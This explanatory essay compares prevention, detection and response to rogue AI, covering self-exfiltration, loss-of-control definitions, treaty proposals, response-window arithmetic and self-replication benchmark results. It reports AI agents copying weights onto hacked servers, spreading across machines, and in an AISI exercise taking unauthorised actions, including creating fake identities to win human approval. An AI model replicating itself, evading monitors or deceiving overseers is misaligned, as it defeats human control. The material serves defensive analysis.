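# Prevention versus detection and response against rogue AI systems

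## What rogue AI is, and what prevention, detection and response mean

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside anyone's control and against the intentions of its developer and operator. People who plan for such systems divide the work into three stages. Prevention means keeping anyone from building, deploying or releasing a dangerous system. Detection means noticing that a system has gone rogue and identifying it as the cause of whatever is going wrong. Response means containing and removing a rogue system once it exists.

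Most research so far concerns prevention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) attributes this partly to a common assumption that nobody could manage a rogue system once it had escaped control. If that assumption is right, money spent on response is mostly wasted, but if it is wrong, the focus on prevention leaves a large gap in the defences.

### Models, weights, agents and compute

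A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in a very large network until the outputs improve. Engineers do not write that behaviour line by line. The connection strengths are called weights, and the file that holds them is the trained model, so anyone who has the file can run a copy.

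Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, puts the first stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model takes far less compute, and many companies rent out suitable servers over the internet. A thief who copies the weights, or a model that copies its own, avoids the cost of development.

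Copying also leaves the original in place, and the copy works equally well on any suitable hardware. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues write that a hosting site can take down its download page, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also can't make people who hold those copies install a fix. Stolen weights would pose the same problem, though as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

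A model on its own only produces outputs. An AI agent is a system built around a model. It uses tools to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight, and can create files, act on websites or hand tasks to other agents. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights to machines that its developer does not control. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents could run unnoticed inside the developer's own data centre, so a rogue deployment does not require an escape.

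In February 2026, before the incidents of that summer, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. But in at least one laboratory study, experimenters had presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model had copied them to new servers.

### When a rogue AI becomes a loss of control

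Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If an agent copies itself to a rented server and the server's owner switches it off the same afternoon, the agent has gone rogue, but there has been no loss of control under this definition.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the glossary of the International AI Safety Report both define loss of control as leaving "no clear path to regaining control". This differs from a definition based on how costly it is to regain control. If the only remedy were to shut down a country's data centres for a week, regaining control would be extremely costly, but the path would be clear. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*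 (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, uses a broader definition: human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, regardless of how difficult recovery is. The study also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Officials who work from different definitions will declare an emergency at different times, or not at all.

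The "extremely costly or impossible" wording is useful because its two halves call for different policies, and Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on this distinction. In the extremely costly case, people can still regain control, so they need a response plan covering who may disconnect which networks, on what evidence, and how to restore them afterwards. A response plan is useless if regaining control is impossible, because it starts too late to change anything. An AI system would make regaining control impossible by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no opponent or coalition could stop it.

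If humans could not regain control once an AI went rogue, only work done in advance could help. Gruetzemacher proposes listing the scenarios in which this would happen and removing the conditions that make recovery impossible. For example, robots could be required to stop working unless infrastructure under human control periodically renews a cryptographic authorisation, with the check built into the robots' hardware. Power stations could have a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass. Neither measure would stop an AI from going rogue, but both are meant to make recovery possible, even if it would still involve extreme losses.

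Gruetzemacher calls all of this resilience, but it helps to separate hardening from resilience. Hardening means making infrastructure resistant to attack in advance, whoever the attacker is, as the power-station switch does. Resilience is society's ability to limit damage and recover, whatever the cause, such as by having food supplies that hold up through weeks without working networks. Resilience can also make response more likely, because a government that expects its population to starve during a network shutdown will hesitate to order one.

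The distinction would be harder to draw in an emergency, because officials may not know which kind of incident they have, and the kind can change while they deliberate. A system with one copy on one server may be easy to remove, but may not be a month later. The response window is the time between when a rogue system emerges and the point after which response can no longer prevent catastrophe.

### The chain of defence

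The stages of response come from ordinary computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance, SP 800-61, on how organisations should handle break-ins and similar incidents. Its 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review after the incident. The stages Gruetzemacher lists for AI closely match that cycle.

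*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2012 edition and arranges the same work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Nelson and colleagues made the change because incidents used to be rare and were usually over within a day or two, whereas now they are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. When recovery takes that long, an organisation that saves its lessons for a review at the end learns them too late.

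Suppose a company has trained a capable programming agent, and the agent might copy its own weights to servers it rents under a false name.

Prevention succeeds if a complete copy of the model's weights never reaches somebody else's machine. The company might test the model, find it dangerous and decide not to deploy it, or it might run the model only on machines that cannot send out a file as large as the weights. A company whose model has never escaped cannot easily tell whether its safeguards are good or the model is harmless.

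The developer might notice the escape from a large outgoing transfer in its logs, but the server company may well notice sooner. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider can compare events across all its customers, and so may spot malicious activity before any one of them does. Detection succeeds when somebody traces the activity to the escaped model while there are still few copies. It can fail because nobody looks, or because people see the damage but blame the wrong culprit. For example, if the agent steals money to pay for its servers, the thefts may look like the work of human criminals. Waiting for plainer evidence is risky because the signs of an attack often become obvious only after its scope has grown.

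Verification means checking that an alarm is real and estimating how serious the incident is. A false alarm could lead the server company to shut down innocent customers' machines, and a real one could be wrongly dismissed. Investigators can also confirm an incident but underestimate its size. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on targets that nobody has examined. For example, investigators who stop after finding three copies of the agent may have missed a fourth. The more damage the next step would do, the more certain responders need to be. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down power grids, and he concedes that such confidence may be hard to reach quickly.

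Containment stops the rogue system from spreading or acting, without necessarily destroying it. In the example, the server company suspends the accounts and cuts their network connections. Containment succeeds once no copy can act freely or make another, even if the files remain on the company's disks. It fails if even one undetected copy is still running. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue inside a monitored environment to learn more, but Nelson and colleagues caution that the intruder may use the delay to break into other systems. Delaying containment seems particularly unwise when the agent can replicate.

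Eradication means removing every working or recoverable copy of the rogue AI. In an ordinary incident, responders delete malicious software, disable the accounts the intruder used and fix the vulnerabilities it exploited on every affected machine in the organisation. Reaching every affected machine is harder with an escaped model, because copies may be held by several companies in several countries and no one has a full list of machines to check.

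Defenders can believe they have eliminated a rogue AI when a usable copy survives. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When reports suggest that the emergency measures are ending, the program restarts the AI. The scenario is a thought experiment, and he admits that a model spread out this way might run extremely slowly. But his advice on the order of steps does not depend on the scenario, because defenders who lift containment while any usable copy survives face the original problem again.

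Recovery restores normal service. The server company rebuilds its machines from clean backups, and the developer repairs the weakness that let the weights out. Nelson and colleagues say that if the intruder is very sophisticated and its methods remain partly unknown, it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised machine. The clearest failure would be restoring a backup that brings the agent back. After a large incident, damage from both the AI and the containment measures would need repair. Gruetzemacher also considers a recovery inadequate if it gets the infrastructure running but leaves power concentrated in a few hands.

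### Containment before and after an escape

Engineers also use "containment" to describe restricting a model that has not escaped. They usually do this with a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an AI system can affect, for example by withholding internet access. The people who build a sandbox set its restrictions, know what is inside and can switch it off. Containing a system after it escapes is a very different task, because defenders must first find it and it runs on other people's machines.

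A sandbox is therefore a form of prevention, and "containment" without a qualifier means containment after escape. The distinction matters because an agent's escape from a sandbox shows that prevention failed, but is not by itself evidence about whether anyone could have caught the agent afterwards.

### Misuse, accidents and adversaries

People tend to use the label "rogue AI" for three different problems. One is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has it write convincing letters. The system does what its user wants, so a person is in control and the police can look for them.

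Accidents among interacting systems have no culprit of this kind. Gruetzemacher gives the example of automated agents that compete for energy or money faster than people can follow, until they drain a resource everyone needs. Nobody wanted the result, and for a time nobody may be able to stop it, but none of the agents resists correction, and disconnecting them from each other ends the problem. For such cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators install beforehand and can reset quickly, like the trading halts that US stock markets impose when prices collapse.

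An AI system that works against its overseers is a harder case because it adapts to whatever they do. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures, each kept in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. "Works against" describes the system's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define deception and the evasion of oversight by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system is conscious or feels anything.

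The categories overlap in some cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the deliberate release of a highly autonomous agent among the ways to lose control. Such a release begins as misuse and becomes rogue AI when the agent defies the person who released it and nobody else can stop it. Societies could also hand over so many decisions to AI that people gradually lose the ability to take them back, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Gruetzemacher counts this among the accidents, but it is hard to handle through incident response because there may be no escaped copy to find and no particular moment when an alarm should sound.

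The adversarial case divides people most sharply, over whether a failure of prevention is final once a dangerous system is loose. Nobody can recall a copied file, and a system that adapts to its pursuers may get better at hiding as their search methods improve. But every copy needs chips and electricity, and the owners of those might be able to cut it off.

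## The case for preventing first and the case for detecting first

The case for putting prevention first is that nobody can take back a file once it has been copied, so the best time to stop a dangerous system is before anyone builds it. Those who would put detection first doubt that governments can stop every developer in the world indefinitely, so they want someone watching for any dangerous system that is built anyway.

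### Where prevention can act

The most thorough form of prevention is not to train the model. That leaves no weights to steal and no system to monitor, but everyone loses whatever good the model would have done. The decision also rests on guesswork, because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it.

A developer can instead train and test the model, then decide not to deploy it. Testing gives the developer better evidence for this decision, but the weights now exist, and a rogue deployment could begin inside the company during the tests. If the developer uses the model, prevention means securing the weights against thieves and against the model itself. This keeps most of the benefits, but the weights have to stay secure for as long as they are dangerous.

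*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for stopping before training and includes a full draft treaty. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. The proposal aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades.

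### What the MIRI agreement would halt

A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the amount of computation that goes into training. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. The draft sets these limits:

- Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only training methods on an approved list.
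- Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.
- Developers could not put more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into a model that already exists.

The ceiling is low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models. Many of the largest have public weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running them. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

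To enforce this, governments would move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The threshold is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone could keep a smaller cluster, but cheating with it would be slow, since even 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

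Those figures hold only while training methods stay the same. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 16 chips two years would take them about nine days four years later. Single advances can also cut the computation sharply. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and inspectors would have to monitor those too.

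### Why its authors do not trust the later stages

Scher and colleagues object to the alternative of waiting until models look dangerous and stopping then. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, they argue, so a government that waits may act too late. Enforcement also becomes harder once a dangerous model exists, because inspectors can no longer concentrate on large training runs. They must also control who runs the finished model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

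Another alternative is to build better defences and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Effective defences may also come too late. Defenders might one day secure all critical computer systems against AI attacks, but AI will probably be able to carry out such attacks while many systems are still vulnerable. A superintelligence could also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. Scher and colleagues think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They also expect that humanity could not recover from failing to control a superintelligence.

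If they are right, a single failure against a new weapon would be enough for defenders to lose. But the agreement has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which they model parts of their draft, has not met that standard, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

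Hiding chips would be one way to cheat on an agreement. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Partial compliance would also gain little time, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. They concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, and they repeated this in the version of their paper they presented at a conference in 2026.

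A large part of this prevention plan is detection. Governments would track chip sales, monitor electricity use, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers in order to find secret AI projects. But the plan offers much less if a project succeeds before anyone finds it.

### Barak's case for detection

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, published *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* in January 2025. Two of the six thoughts are that detection is more important than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. Barak calls a system aligned if it reliably follows both the letter and the spirit of the rules people have written for it.

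Barak cites his former colleague Butler Lampson, who used to say that alarms keep burglars away more than locks do. The lock in this comparison is a model's refusal to answer a harmful request. Scher and colleagues have a much broader kind of prevention in mind, so someone could agree with Barak that alarms matter more than locks and still want their treaty.

Barak argues that refusal is not enough. Someone determined to build a weapon will not give up just because one model refuses to help. The model also often can't tell who is asking. Perhaps 90% of the people who ask a certain biology question have good reasons, and a refusal denies all of them an answer. Flagging the question for investigation burdens honest users much less, so the company can flag requests that it would not want to refuse.

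Detection also favors the defender over repeated attempts, because an attacker trying to get past refusals needs to succeed only once, whereas one trying to avoid detection must succeed on every query. If refusals fail 2% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of getting an answer. If a monitor catches only 2% of harmful queries, someone who sends 100 of them has the same chance of being caught. This assumes that each query's outcome is independent, which overstates the monitor's chances because an attacker who finds a blind spot can keep using it.

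### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Barak had chosen a strange example. He considered harmful requests from ordinary users a tiny fraction of the risk from powerful AI, and was more worried about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people who oversee it. Greenblatt agreed that detection matters more than prevention, but his reason was that catching an AI system scheming would provide useful evidence and might change what companies and governments do.

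Barak answered that he likes to use existing examples, and that the point about detection applies to more than misuse. If most AI systems are aligned and a small fraction are not, some detection will always be necessary.

This reply only partly answers the objection. A scheming system, like a human attacker, has to avoid detection every time it acts, so that part of Barak's argument carries over. But a user's queries all pass through the company's own servers, where a monitor can read them, while a model that has copied itself to rented machines sends nothing through those servers. Barak's argument is therefore strongest for systems still on their developer's computers.

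### Whether humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence

Barak's claim about survival conflicts with the MIRI position. He argues that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else. North Korea, with an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, is poor and isolated today, but it might have ruled the world with the same arsenal 200 years ago. Barak accepts that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed, but he expects there to be many superintelligent systems, in which case the outcome depends on how much of the total intelligence is working for the defenders.

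Barak treats compute as a rough measure of intelligence. By this measure, defenders hold out as long as D > r × A, where D is the compute working for defence, A is the compute working for attackers, and r is the number of units of defence needed to offset one unit of attack. If defenders have 20% of the world's compute and rogue systems have 0.1%, the defenders can cope with any r below 200. Barak does not claim to know r, only that it is finite. He adds that very large attacks are probably disproportionately difficult, and that aligned systems with far more compute would discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

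Greenblatt pressed Barak on the size of r, using the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life. Greenblatt thought 50 experts could in principle make them and that most of humanity would probably die as a result. Another commenter thought the project was too hard and expected that people could counter it. Barak, who said he was no biologist, thought 5,000 experts working on defence would have a good chance against 50 attackers, a ratio of 100 to 1. Greenblatt suspected that the defenders would need well over 100 to 1, and that even 5,000 experts might not keep deaths below 30%. Still, he agreed that people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI substantially more capable than humans, depending on which AI systems the defenders could use.

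Barak told another commenter that he was not promising safety. He thought people could keep rogue systems at bay if those systems were completely dominated, as North Korea is by the United States, and he explicitly excluded a balance like the one between the United States and Russia. The commenter answered that even a finite ratio can be too high. If an asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1825, nobody could have deflected it in time, even though deflection is possible in principle.

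So Barak's claim is conditional, and the condition could fail even if no rogue system grows stronger. Companies train their models by similar methods, and one model can run as many copies, so a flaw in one system may appear in the others, as a commenter noted. If it does, some of the compute that defenders had counted in D could belong in A.

Barak's own assessment gives some reason to worry about this. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He listed adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a system misbehave, among the unsolved problems. A year earlier he had written that monitoring models need this robustness too. If they lack it, detection has the same weakness as prevention in his approach.

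### Resilience and the distrust of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, would put most of the effort into resilience. They expect AI to spread through society as earlier technologies did, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They still expect shocks, such as a leak of a model's weights or a new model that suddenly makes attacks easier. They want societies to prepare so that these shocks do less harm, for example by building early warning systems and helping software developers use AI to find weaknesses in their own products.

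Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing weights. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of training keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the limits. They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If everyone relies on a few models, one flaw affects everyone, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. And a country that has relied on keeping AI scarce will have weak defences when someone leaks the weights.

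In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they see no comparable physical bottleneck for AI. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months.

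Scher and colleagues identify a physical bottleneck in advanced chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by very few companies. Both sides agree that better algorithms are steadily reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that limits will fail, while Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also restrict research on algorithms. The follow-up essay seems right about the present, when research continues and companies publish model weights. It is weaker as an objection to the treaty, which would stop both that research and the training of stronger models that companies could publish.

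The resilience argument has a gap similar to the one Greenblatt found in Barak's. Kapoor and Narayanan mostly discuss people who use AI to attack others. On misalignment, they expect organisations to let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. This would give little protection against a system that behaves well until it has power. They call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They also concede that some measures they favour, such as publishing model weights, could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now they would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

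### What the disagreement is about

None of these writers wants only one kind of defence. Barak calls prevention essential. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short-term limits on access could give defenders time to prepare, and Scher and colleagues call resilience a noble aim. The MIRI draft includes protection for whistleblowers, and Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend it.

Barak disagrees with Scher and colleagues about whether rogue or loyal systems would have more resources. His argument depends on there being many powerful systems, most of them loyal. Scher and colleagues think that if companies continue as they are, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it at all. If a secret project broke their proposed treaty and produced a rogue superintelligence, the treaty would have made defence harder, because it would have stopped everyone else from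 building anything comparable.

They also disagree about how fast events will move. Scher and colleagues fear that AI systems will take over AI research and produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years, which could erase the defenders' lead before they notice. Barak also expects fast progress, but he thinks it will be continuous and uneven, with no single moment of change. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations take time to adopt new tools. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and presumably a rogue system wouldn't either.

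The hardest disagreement to settle is whether humanity would survive its first failure to prevent a rogue AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the early internet, when worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites, but people were still there to improve security afterwards. Scher and colleagues think a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from the failure, and that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such percentages are personal judgements, with no similar past events to support them.

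That objection weakens any precise estimate, but it does not show that the risk is small. The history of computer security cannot show that either, because it contains only failures that people survived. That history is a reasonable guide to an agent that steals money to rent servers, since investigators who miss it the first time can try again, but they would not get a second attempt against an AI system that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

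## Which kinds of rogue AI leave time to respond

How much time defenders have to respond depends mostly on what the rogue system is doing. An agent slowly buying server space with stolen money might leave them months, while one about to release a virus might leave them minutes. Once the virus is out, switching off the agent won't stop it.

### How to measure the window

Defenders have to fit four steps into the response window, W, which starts when the rogue system emerges: they must notice that something is wrong, attribute it to a rogue AI, decide what to do, and act. Response can work only if

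time to notice + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < W

Meeting this condition does not guarantee success, because defenders can act in time and still choose a measure that fails.

The time each step takes adds up, so a fast step helps little if another is slow. A company that can cut the power to a server in ten seconds may still act too late if it needs three weeks to find out which server to shut off. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. Circuit breakers deal with such cases because people make the decision beforehand.

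For a system that spreads by copying itself, W depends on how quickly the copies multiply. Suppose there are N₀ copies at the start, the number doubles every d days, and response can no longer prevent catastrophe once there are N∗ copies. After t days there are N₀ × 2^(t/d) copies. The window closes when that number reaches N∗, and solving for t gives

W = d × log₂(N∗/N₀)

Growing from 10 copies to 10,000 takes about ten doublings. Defenders therefore have about 70 days if the population doubles every week, or about 10 days if it doubles every day. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows N∗. The number of copies is also a crude measure of danger, since ten copies that control a power grid could do more harm than 10,000 on home computers.

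The formula is still useful for comparing defences. Anything that doubles d also doubles the window. But making society able to withstand ten times as many copies adds only about 3.3 doublings, which extends a ten-day window to about thirteen days if the population doubles daily. Late discovery shortens the window for the same reason. Defenders who first notice the problem at 1,000 copies have 3.3 doublings left, which is about 23 days if the population doubles weekly and just over three days if it doubles daily.

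Real populations would grow less smoothly, because they would run short of vulnerable machines and defenders would remove some copies while others spread. Epidemiologists allow for this with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes.

N∗ is also different from the number of copies at which nobody can find them all. A population might be too scattered to eradicate but still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and as long as that is true, there is still time to respond.

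### What replication tests show

Most evidence about d comes from laboratory tests of whether models can copy themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced a set of such tests, RepliBench, in 2025. It divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on a new machine and keeping it running there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety group Palisade Research, summarises the first results. On 15 of the 20 task families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

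AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* has later figures for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

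An agent's success rate on separate tasks overstates its chance of completing the whole job. If replication takes four steps and an agent has an independent 60% chance of completing each, it completes all four only about 13% of the time. The gap is smaller if the agent can easily retry failed steps, unless a failed attempt alerts somebody.

Air and colleagues tested the whole job in May 2026. They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a set of weights onto it and start a working replica. Success rates rose steeply between releases:

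| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working replica |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which anyone can download. A smaller Qwen model with public weights copied itself in 33% of runs, using a single chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour. All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so its figure measures what it could do when it cooperated.

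Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In the longest demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from one machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each replica attacked one further target, so the chain gained about one machine every 54 minutes. At that pace, a single chain would need just over a year to reach 10,000 machines. If every copy instead made another each hour, 10 copies would become 10,000 in about ten hours, but nobody has observed growth like that.

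Hourly doubling would require every copy to keep finding new targets, but Air and colleagues had given the agents each target's address. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers that have suitable chips and are reachable from the internet. If so, d depends much more on how long an agent spends searching than on how long it spends copying.

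The test servers also had fewer defences than real ones. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", as Futurism reported in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim to attract attention. That seems right for an ordinary office, but less so for places that can run a large model. Air and colleagues point out that large model transfers are routine in AI data centres.

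They also compare the copying time with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. Growth from 10 copies to 10,000 would take about ten days if the number doubled daily, but about ten weeks if it doubled weekly, so detection would take up only a seventh of that time. The comparison is alarming only if the doubling time is short, and the experiment did not measure doubling time outside the laboratory.

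Anthropic studied a slower kind of replicator in October 2026 and found that models with 30 billion or fewer parameters (learned numbers) could already do many of the individual tasks in replication but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* describes two experiments. In one, Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In the other, a model coordinated the spread of a second model through a controlled virtual network, reaching all eight available machines in four of five trials.

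Anthropic said that small models might be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reported mixed reactions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but detected "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the likelihood was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Martin's scepticism fits the experiments, since neither experiment had a model both break into cheap devices and run on them.

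A model spread across TV boxes would presumably run slowly, which might lengthen d. But it would run on machines that nobody monitors and have no central point to shut off. Anthropic expects such slow replicators to be an early sign of faster ones that can break into better-defended machines, as The Indian Express reported in *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). If the slow ones do come first, the first outbreak might be bad enough to prompt action and still slow enough for the action to work.

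Evidence for autonomous replication remains thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated it "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed pointed in opposite directions. That rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. Their review covers models up to mid-2025, so it misses the large gains that Air and colleagues measured. They also doubt that responsible researchers can ever test the most dangerous abilities realistically. A fully realistic test of replication would mean releasing a replicator on the internet, so a reliable figure for d may not exist until an outbreak happens.

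A model that can replicate may not try to do so unprompted. Air and colleagues instructed their models to replicate, and they note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a harsher scenario, in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's services to reclaim resources. Results on inclination help to estimate how likely an outbreak is, but they matter less for estimating how much time there is to respond once one has begun, and someone who released a replicator on purpose would tell it to spread.

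### Four questions about any rogue system

The growth formula only covers systems that spread. To compare the others, it helps to ask four questions about each:

- How fast does it grow?
- Can anyone see it before it strikes?
- What does it depend on that defenders control?
- Can people undo the harm?

Defenders may stop a rogue system and still be unable to reverse the damage it has done. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue agent that writes and distributes malware from a data centre. People detect and terminate the agent, but only after the malware has done significant damage. Companies can pay to repair computers, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an attack on a hospital.

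### Systems that one owner can still switch off

The mildest case is an agent that goes beyond what it was authorised to do during a task. VOA Dari's *عاملهای هوش مصنوعی در جریان آزمایشهای امنیتی دست به اقدامات غیرمجاز زدند* reports on 122 runs of a simulated cybersecurity exercise that AISI described in August 2026. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs, 17 by an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious incident, an agent wrote malicious code and created false online identities to persuade a person to approve it. AISI said none of this caused real damage outside the test.

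An agent like this doesn't multiply, and its operator can end the run at any moment, so nearly all the time in the inequality is spent noticing the problem. Someone who reads the logs while the agent works may have time to stop it, but by the next morning the agent will have done whatever it was going to do. Requiring a person's approval before consequential actions helps, but the fake identities in AISI's exercise show that an agent may try to get that approval by fraud.

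A rogue deployment inside a developer's data centre is much more dangerous, and it may not need to grow. A developer might already be running thousands of copies of a model. If many of them go rogue together, N₀ may already be close to N∗, and the growth formula gives almost no time to respond. The agents might also have access to the company's code and monitoring systems, which could let them hide what they were doing.

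But the company controls every machine involved, so it can switch them off without persuading a foreign government or searching the internet for copies. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without heavy regulation, only developers are likely to stop an adversarial system before defenders need restrictions beyond a single data centre. He thinks an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve many, rather than two or three.

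Responding therefore stops being easy once the weights are copied outside the company. It could become hard sooner if the agents change something that outlasts the shutdown. For example, if they tampered with the training of the company's next model, turning off the current one wouldn't fix the problem.

A few newly escaped copies are harder to reach because they run on other people's machines, but there are still few machines to find. The most capable models may also need much more hardware than the models that Air and colleagues copied. Such a system couldn't run on just any server it broke into, so it may have to rent expensive equipment, and the owner could cut off its access.

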